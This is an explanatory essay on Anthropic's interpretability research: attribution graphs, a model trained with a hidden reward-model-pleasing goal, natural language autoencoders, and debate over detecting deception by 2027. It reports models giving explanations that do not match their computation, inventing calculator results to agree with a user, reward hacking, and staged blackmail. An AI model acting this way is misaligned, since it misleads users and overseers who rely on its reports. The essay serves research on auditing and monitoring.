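Inhibiting the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Inhibiting it only where it affected certain attention heads in the middle layers worked just as well. Making the wrong option look more harmful to the model raised accuracy to 81%, but making the right option look less harmful did not reliably help, and the researchers could not explain why. They also had not worked out how error terms interacted with the refusal feature.

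An intervention that works on most of 129 questions is much stronger evidence than a graph for a single prompt. The behaviour was visible in Haiku's outputs, so the study explained it rather than discovered it. The study also does not show that Haiku was following a strategy to mislead users. A model consistently following such a strategy would have scored close to zero, while a score near 50% fits better with two competing signals of similar strength.

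Before its training as an assistant, the same model answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements, so the later training must have created the mechanism or extended it to these questions. The researchers found signs of similar interactions when users described medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice, but presented all of these findings as preliminary.

Outright refusal may depend less on attention scores. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that freezing all attention scores while steering models with refusal directions reduced performance by only 8.75%.

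Haiku can also withhold an answer to fit an assigned role. In Anthropic's August 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Kauvar told Haiku it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When it played a graduate student or had no assigned role, it correctly simplified the root to 3√3.

In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children, which activated features for playing the part of a child, and these strengthened features for "I don't know". When Kauvar strengthened one of the features for children and asked Haiku its age without giving it a role, Haiku said it was five. A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was inactive when Haiku, as the "preschool student", gave the square root of 25, and strengthening it there made a refusal more likely.

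This evidence comes from one graph and a few steering tests, and the behaviour was noticeable without a graph. But it shows that "I don't know" can result from a role as well as from a lack of knowledge, so someone testing a model's abilities should not always assume that this answer means the model lacks the knowledge.

### Explanations that do not match the computation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its graph had shown two parallel paths instead, and a graph of the longer conversation that included this question showed the same features, so the description was wrong. The researchers suggested that Haiku learns to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it, which it does by imitating explanations in its training text. On this account, Haiku was not concealing its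 method, because it had not been taught to report on its own computation.

The features for addition were more general than the researchers had expected. One feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also fired in tables of astronomical measurements, business accounts and academic citations. For example, a citation dates volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku's most likely prediction for the year changed to 1998. That is good evidence that the feature does the same job in citations as in arithmetic.

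A wrong explanation matters more when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because people may rely on that reasoning to check the model. Lindsey and colleagues compared three prompts that required Haiku to multiply a number by 5 and round the result down:

| Number to multiply by 5 | User's suggested answer | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | 4 | The root is 0.8 | Haiku took the square root of 64 |
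| cos 23423 | None | A calculator gives −0.8939 | A guess, with no visible calculation |
| cos 23423 | 4 | The cosine is about 0.8 | Haiku divided the suggested 4 by 5 |

Haiku had no calculator and could not work out the cosine. The true value is about 0.755, which makes 3 the right answer to the second and third questions. In the third case, Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate result that would produce it. When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 and 3, Haiku gave the cosine as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, and confirmed the user's answer each time. On the square root question, it answered 4 whatever the user suggested.

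Earlier researchers caught models reasoning in misleading ways by changing the prompt and watching the answer. A graph can reveal the same thing from a single prompt, which would help an investigator who does not know what to change. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find, so the test was easier than a real audit. The graph also could not show why Haiku used the suggestion at all, because that depended on attention. The evidence that Haiku invented the calculator result is weaker, since the error terms could have hidden some calculation.

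### Steps that the answer leaves out

Haiku can also choose a word long before writing it. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

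These features also influenced the words in between. For instance, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted a feature for "green", 73% of the sampled lines ended in "green". Steering at other positions had no effect on the last word.

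To test how general this was, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. This shows that Haiku can usually write towards a word chosen in advance, but it doesn't show that Haiku normally chooses one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

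Of the case studies, this one gives the clearest evidence of an unexpected mechanism in ordinary behaviour. Planning a rhyme is harmless, but a model could presumably plan other outputs the same way, and someone reading only the text so far would not see it. Lindsey and colleagues also saw a parallel with the cosine question, where Haiku started from the desired answer and worked back to a step that would produce it.

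Haiku also took an unstated step when answering a medical question. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen. Haiku had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose disturbed vision. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers inhibited those features, Haiku instead asked about reduced appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

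The intervention supports the account, but this was a textbook case. For another patient, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish between two heart problems. But the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

Anthropic researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Haiku used many of the same features to find the answer in all three languages, and separate features to set the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in each language. They had to set the synonym features to about four times their normal strength.

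Translated paragraphs on varied topics also shared many features in the middle layers, and they shared more in Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic later found that the overlap between English and French was greater in the last sentence of a paragraph than in the first, probably because the model builds a fuller representation as it reads. If features for harmful requests are shared in the same way, a safety check developed in English might also work in other languages, though these experiments did not test that.

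### A hidden goal that was always active

The last case study examined a version of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had deliberately given a flaw. They had trained it on fictional documents about a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have strange preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model then began to satisfy other preferences that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models.

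Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using general text and the fictional documents but no conversations with an assistant. One feature represented the preferences described in the documents. It fired on all 100 short messages that they presented as part of a conversation, though they had expected it to fire only when a preference was relevant. When they removed the conversation format, it fired on only one message, a request for a poem. Training had apparently tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant.

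The researchers then inhibited this feature and several related ones:

- After writing a poem, the model often added a verse about the task itself, although it had never received direct training to do so. The probability fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, it told users to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. These figures fell to 6% and 0%.
- When asked for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". With the features inhibited, it answered "Vegetables".

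In the graph for the soup question, the features for the hidden goal had only a weak effect. Stronger paths ran directly from features for cooking to "Chocolate". Direct training on recipes had apparently created a simple habit alongside the general goal, so an auditor who removed one mechanism could leave the other in place.

The researchers already knew which goal the model had deliberately been given, so they were explaining it rather than discovering it. Other Anthropic teams have investigated the same model without being told its goal. The finding that the model always represented the goal was still new, and it suggests that auditors should examine features active in every conversation. This may work less well on a goal that develops gradually in ordinary training. Here, documents described the preferences explicitly, which probably made it easier for the transcoder to learn a clear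 feature for them. Lindsey and colleagues left open whether their methods could find subtler goals.

### From short prompts to real incidents

These findings come from short, simple prompts. The method could not handle more than about a hundred tokens, partly for engineering reasons and partly because longer prompts produce more complicated graphs. Each graph also explains only one output token, while a model's reasoning may span several paragraphs with no single decisive word. A long task in which a model goes wrong gradually is therefore much harder to trace than any of these examples.

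Lindsey and colleagues believed they would not have guessed many of the mechanisms in advance, but called this a subjective judgement. They had not recorded predictions beforehand or compared their method with others in a blind test. In a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, one reader hoped to see the method tested on problems where the right answer had more outside confirmation, such as difficult auditing games.

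By 2026 Anthropic was using attribution graphs as one of several tools for investigating newer models. According to its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers who have found important features in a worrying transcript can build a graph from them to understand the behaviour more fully. The work on desperation and blackmail in Claude Haiku 4.5 used connections between features in a similar way, but in a staged test rather than a real incident.

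## What was promised for 2027, and could the promise be kept?

Circuit tracing was a main reason for optimism among Anthropic's leaders in the spring of 2025. That April, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He separately forecast that he would "bet strongly" on people being able to rely on interpretability within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, to show what was wrong with a very advanced model, which he called a true "MRI for AI".

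Anthropic's goal and Amodei's forecast of what was likely are not strictly promises. A company can reasonably aim for something it will probably not achieve, and Amodei gave no odds for 2027. He doesn't explain in the essay how the two dates fit together. Perhaps he saw detecting most problems in ordinary models as a step toward diagnosing very advanced ones.

The earlier date seems to reflect the pace of AI more than the pace of interpretability. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. If they arrived in 2027, an MRI that first worked in 2032 would be too late.

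Amodei hoped that models could eventually be given a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, to diagnose a problem, treat it and then look again. But he thought it was too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it was not clear what a law should require of companies. The 2027 goal is similarly unclear, since nearly every word in it is open to interpretation.

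"Problems" could mean anything from a habit of adding chocolate to recipes to a plan to deceive the developer. "Most" could refer to kinds of problem or to individual cases, and it gives trivial and dangerous faults the same weight. "Reliably" could mean that the tools miss little, that they raise few false alarms, or that a different team would get the same result. "Can" could mean that a method works once after months of effort, or that it works on every new model before release. "By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which in early December 2026 is less than four weeks away, or by the end of it, which is almost 13 months away.

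### What became of the goal

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, listed four defences against AI systems that act against people's wishes: better training, interpretability, monitoring combined with public disclosure, and coordination across industry and society, including laws. In the passage on interpretability he gave no deadline. He wrote that by looking inside a model, researchers can "in principle" work out what it would do in a situation they cannot stage, or whether it is saying something it believes to be false. He compared this to opening a watch that still keeps good time and finding a part that will soon fail. The comparison is a little generous, because researchers do not understand models as fully as a watchmaker understands a watch.

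The essay's dated goal, which Amodei thought feasible during 2026, was to train Claude so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values and principles. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, noted that Amodei often cited the constitution as a protection against various risks, and that it also sets Anthropic's products apart from those of competitors. Still, interpretability had moved closer to practical use, as Anthropic had begun using it in audits of new models before release to look for evidence of deception, power-seeking or a tendency to behave differently during tests.

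By September 2026, Amodei was worried that AI might advance too quickly for interpretability to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He warned that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He called for companies to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In 2025 he had been very sceptical that such a slowdown was possible.

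Amodei had also written in 2025 that compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. But the evidence that helped change his mind in 2026 came from the behaviour of AI agents, which was recognisably wrong without anyone reading their activations. In an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task.

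In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how well we can look inside it", along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

These later passages neither repeat nor withdraw the 2027 goal, but express a general aim with no date. The role Amodei gives to interpretability has changed less than the missing date might suggest, because the 2025 essay had already described it as something to use alongside training and other safeguards. The interpretability team moved away from full reverse engineering, a change it announced on 3 December 2026. This is compatible with the 2027 goal, since people can detect a problem without understanding the whole model.

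### What would count as meeting it

A testable version of the goal needs at least three figures. The detection rate is the share of real problems that the tools find. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that they flag as problems. Coverage is the share of all the kinds of problem a model might have, including kinds nobody has thought of, that the tools can detect.

Suppose auditors run 1,000 checks, each for one particular problem in one model. Suppose also that the problem is present in 20 of the checks, the detection rate is 90% and the false alarm rate is 5%.

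| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The tools have found 18 of the 20 problems, so they have detected most of them. Yet only 18 of the 67 alarms are real, about 27%. In general, if p is the share of checks in which a problem is present, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

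share of alarms that are real = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real problems to about 65%. If problems were ten times rarer and the false alarm rate stayed at 5%, the share would fall to 3.5%, and auditors would have to investigate about 29 alarms for each real problem they found.

Whether 49 false alarms are too many depends on how the alarms are used. They are probably acceptable in an audit before release. If each alarm took a researcher two hours to investigate, about as long as a successful attribution graph took in 2025, all 67 would take 134 hours. Monitoring a million ordinary conversations at the same rate would be useless, because it would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

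A check that raises no alarm lowers the chance of a problem from 2% to 2 in 933, or about 0.2%. How reassuring that is depends on which two problems the tools missed. If they found 18 cases of excessive caution and missed two of deception, they would have met the goal as Amodei worded it without detecting the kind of problem that made it urgent.

Coverage is the hardest figure to obtain. Suppose the same models also have 20 problems of a kind that nobody has thought of and the tools can't detect. The auditors would still measure a detection rate of 90%, because they would count only the problems they knew about. The true rate would be 18 out of 40, or 45%. Even if a lucky false alarm led them to one more, the tools would have missed most of the problems.

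Researchers have a few ways to estimate how many problems they are missing, none fully satisfactory. They can test auditors on models with deliberately planted flaws. Amodei's essay mentions one such exercise, in which several teams found the flaw, some with help from interpretability. But these tests cover only flaws that somebody thought of. Auditors could also record their findings before a model's release, then count how many of the problems found in use they had predicted. This would include unexpected problems, but only those that eventually became visible.

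Another approach is to estimate the total number of problems from the overlap between two methods, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. If interpretability finds 18 problems, behavioural tests find 15, and 12 of these are the same, the estimated total is 18 × 15 / 12, or about 22. Together, the methods have found 21 different problems, so only one or two seem to be missing. The estimate assumes that the two methods fail independently. If some problems are hard for both to find, as a well-hidden one probably would be, the true number is higher.

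A fair test of the goal would use models that are current in 2027 and auditors who don't know what they are looking for. It would count serious problems separately from trivial ones, report false alarms, and show what the tools found that behavioural tests had missed. Detecting more than half of the serious problems would count as "most". Amodei set no such test in his essay, so Anthropic could claim to have met the goal on much weaker evidence, while critics who wanted much more could say it had failed.

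### The case against high reliability

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who had once shared the hopes in Amodei's essay, wrote the best-known reply to it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), he argued that current research would not produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. He was just as pessimistic about behavioural tests. He agreed with the usual argument for interpretability that these tests are deeply flawed, but thought that people who made this argument overlooked equally fundamental problems in interpretability methods.

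The tools miss part of the computation, and researchers may misread the part they do capture. Nanda also suspected that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned patterns. He guessed that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he couldn't be sure. Researchers can't tell how much of an ordinary model they have understood, because they have no known correct explanation to compare theirs with.

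Proving that something is absent is harder still, because a researcher who finds no circuit for deceiving users may have looked in the wrong place. Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 features, chosen at random from the roughly 12 million in use in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and finds nothing dangerous. The auditor can then be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 10,000 features are dangerous, which still allows for up to about 3,600 among the 12 million. This assumes that the auditor would recognise a dangerous feature on sight. It also ignores everything outside the dictionary, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

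A commenter on Nanda's post suggested getting round this problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understood. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be hiding. Another commenter agreed in principle but replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20 to 50% of the small parts of models they described. Anthropic's replacement models are a step towards the first commenter's idea, but the one for its research model matched the original only half the time on harder tokens. A third objection was that even a faithful copy could carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, so running it would not guarantee that people understood it.

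Nanda's argument is strong against the idea that interpretability could certify a superintelligence as safe, but weaker against the 2027 goal. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome, whereas a tool that detects most problems could miss four in ten. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal on the models of 2027 even if he is right about superintelligence. He was also unsure of his forecast, because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. Yet Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead".

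Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader objection in 2025. They argued that large models are complex systems that people may never be able to reduce to mechanisms simple enough to grasp, and that years of research had produced little practical insight. Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, gave a general answer to such objections a few months later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He pointed out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

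Potts is right that researchers have exceptional access to models. They can record every activation and repeat any experiment exactly, which no biologist can do with a brain. But access doesn't make an explanation short enough for a person to follow. Medicine is perhaps a better comparison for the 2027 goal. Doctors can diagnose many diseases without a complete account of the body because they learn from operations and later illness which diagnoses were right. Interpretability researchers rarely get that kind of confirmation.

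Potts cited some successes in the field. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier using a new method for explaining a network's outputs, and the discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design new kinds of language model. These successes improved models but did not make them safer, and Potts conceded that interpretability had not come close to achieving its safety aims. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to foresee the problem or help fix it.

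That example supports an argument that Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made two years earlier in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie thought that whatever people wanted to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it, especially countering deceptive alignment, the main target of the research. Segerie also warned that successful interpretability could speed up AI progress.

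Segerie has since revised some of these views. The success of sparse autoencoders surprised Segerie, who came to think that calling auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach" was a little too strong. Segerie instead claimed that auditing for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability. Segerie also thought the fear of speeding up AI progress was probably wrong, but still couldn't name a technique from reverse engineering that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

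Segerie also doubted that a list of features could ever rule out danger. He expected that a dictionary trained on a sleeper agent, using only text that did not trigger the backdoor, would contain no feature for deception. This is the problem of coverage again, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the dictionary's training text. He acknowledged that the example might be slightly unfair, because the data used to create a sleeper agent contains the deceptive behaviour.

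### One imperfect layer among several

Critics and defenders of interpretability agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nanda wants developers to keep investing in it as one of several layers of defence. For example, a probe that takes little compute could screen everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. Such a layer can be valuable even if it misses a lot, as long as it doesn't miss the same things as the other layers.

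The invented case of 1,000 checks shows what a second layer would add if it also had a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first layer's.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Problems found, of 20 | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Either layer objects | 19.8 | 0.2 | 96 |
| Both layers object | 16.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

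Developers most worried about missing a problem would act when either layer raises an alarm, and would accept nearly twice as many false alarms. Those who need to act on alarms automatically might do so only when both layers raise one, and would then miss more problems. If the two layers always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing under either rule.

There is some reason to expect different mistakes from interpretability. Companies heavily train a model's answers to sound like a friendly assistant's, and another commenter on Nanda's post argued that the model's internals might therefore be a more reliable guide than its words. Researchers in AI control, who try to keep even untrustworthy models from doing harm, respond to the same worry by looking for protections that don't depend on what the model says about itself, such as evidence that it can't carry out an attack.

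Interpretability would lose this advantage if developers trained models on its results. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that machine learning researchers hold back from training to measure performance honestly. He therefore advised strong caution about training production models directly on features or circuits. Olah had considered a somewhat similar practice in 2019.

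Even using a check's results to choose between models gradually makes the check less reliable. Suppose a check catches a flaw 90% of the time, and a company retrains its model after every alarm without removing the flaw. If the check's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions will pass is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The company would then release a flawed model that had passed the check. For this reason, Amodei also advised against using the diagnosis too many times while developing a single model.

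He thought interpretability could be worthwhile without being complete. He called it "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. Potts also supports investing in interpretability but relies less on its results. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should base those judgements on a massive amount of hostile behavioural testing in the near term. They should also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects that behavioural tests will inevitably start to fail as the stakes rise.

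This is a good argument for funding the research, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has met a goal that contains the words "reliably" and "most". By the end of 2027, the company could plausibly show that its tools find more than half of a set of problems that somebody already knows about. It is much less likely to show this for problems nobody knows about, which are the ones that should worry a developer when an audit finds nothing.

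## Which methods for reading activations came after circuit tracing?

Starting in August 2025, Anthropic's researchers also published methods for reading what a model represents at a given moment without splitting that representation into all its parts, which is a narrower task than circuit tracing.

Persona vectors, published in August 2025, are directions in a model's activation space that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and to avoid it, and the difference between the average activations in the two cases is the direction. As with the difference-in-means method in AxBench, someone has to specify the trait in advance.

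In April 2026 Anthropic published a study by Sofroniew and colleagues of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, another character or the assistant, so a reading of "desperation" doesn't show who is desperate.

Activation oracles, introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the other model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The researchers took activations from the marker that opens the assistant's turn and asked the oracle for the word. Anthropic reports that oracles trained on a model's activations could also answer questions about versions of that model that had received further training.

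*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, however, reports that the public oracles for Qwen3, an open model, often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and gave confident but invented details when pressed. They had been trained mostly to predict words near an activation, so an oracle could appear to succeed by paraphrasing those words. An oracle can also use the question to guess an answer, but Anthropic's next method doesn't use questions.

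### A round trip through words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers grade the text indirectly, by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both parts from copies of the model under study. They insert the activation h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of one token's embedding, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer h came from. It reads the paragraphs, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the average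 squared error,

L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations differ from the average by 0.5 on this squared measure and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Untrained copies don't work because the verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore start by cutting passages off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start alone, the reconstructions explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. However,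 the verbaliser starts out imitating Claude's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

The verbaliser then learns by reinforcement learning. For the open models, it writes several texts about each activation, and training makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier style. The reconstructor learns from the same texts by ordinary training. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising this figure from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

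The loss doesn't require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the warm start, some texts became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

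### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line about a carrot for which Haiku had planned the rhyme "rabbit", and read the activation at the line break. The text described a comic verse, probably about a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the poem, they edited the text and used the change to steer Claude:

1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
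2. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, which gave two activations.
3. They subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added this direction to Claude's real activation at the line break, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

In an invented example with two numbers, the reconstruction from the original text is (0.6, 0.8) and the one from the edited text is (0.8, 0.6), so Δ is (0.2, −0.2). The subtraction cancels any error that both reconstructions share. Claude's real activation is (3, 4), which has length 5. With α at 0.5, the researchers would add a step of length 2.5 along Δ, about (1.77, −1.77), giving a new activation of (4.77, 2.23).

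The edit worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became about equally common, but some lines stopped making sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme. The same method did change the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

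These results are fair evidence that the text captured something Claude uses, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt implied that Claude would earn a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

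### When plausible text is false

NLA texts also contain falsehoods, which the researchers call confabulations. The texts about the couplet mentioned an introductory sentence that was not in the prompt. The text for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

To learn when to trust the texts, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check their claims about the prompt. Claims about the general theme were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to show whether any single claim was true. The share of false claims changed little during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

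Researchers can check a claim about a prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for a claim about what the model suspects or intends, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, attribute the problem to the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it describes the activation correctly. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a poem about the sea" for every passage about tax law, and for nothing else. The reconstructor would learn the association and reconstruct the activations just as accurately as from a correct description. The warm start makes such a large mismatch unlikely, but it does much less to prevent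 wrong details.

Some evidence supports this distinction. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and his texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

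An early outside test was also largely negative. Researchers gave three open models competition maths problems with known answers and had them answer immediately, without written working. They read the NLA text for the last activation before each answer. Some texts mentioned a suitable method or intermediate number, but the texts rarely formed a coherent line of reasoning, did not reliably predict the model's answer, and almost never explained a wrong one. The verbaliser might also have invented the working from its guess at the problem and the answer. These NLAs reconstructed the activations poorly, so the test is weaker evidence about better ones.

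*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a November paper from Anthropic's Fellows Program, looked for information that Qwen3-8B represents but can't report well, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen usually identified the language more accurately from a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of a few activations than from the essay itself. The same was true of a blogger's age group and a book's period. An NLA can therefore bring out knowledge that a model fails to express when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the original texts alone, so a developer with a stronger model may not need the NLA for this.

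Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase of training. In this phase, they used another model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise verifiably false ones. Doing this throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges. They also let the verbaliser use several layers and earlier positions in the text, which improved results on most of their tests.

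But the most important result on NLAs supports the critics. All the NLAs' scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, but with further training their scores for mathematical reasoning and for dating books fell while their reconstructions kept improving. A developer who judged an NLA only by its reconstructions could make it less useful for audits without noticing.

### A list of words from one matrix

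The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons, is much simpler and gives only a ranked list of the words that an activation makes more likely. An older tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring matrix U directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The J-lens first translates the activation into the final layer's coordinates.

To find the translation, researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The resulting table of rates is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix per layer, Jₗ. The readout is then

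lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jₗh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before it scores the tokens.

The averaging separates what an activation generally stands for from its use in one prompt. In an invented example, strengthening a direction changes the score of "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three prompts, and the score of "eight" by 3, −3 and 0. The effect on "eight" is larger in the first prompt, which might ask how many legs a spider has. But the average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens returns "spider".

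### Report, control and reasoning

In July 2026 Anthropic used the J-lens to argue that Claude has something like a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars first proposed, in which the brain has many specialised processors and a thought becomes conscious when it is available to all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the representations the J-lens can read do a similar job. It takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

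The first tests examined how the model reports its thoughts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, Claude said "Rugby".

Claude also had some control over what the lens showed. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". When it had to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". A concept appeared less often when Claude was told to ignore it than when it was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when the concept wasn't mentioned.

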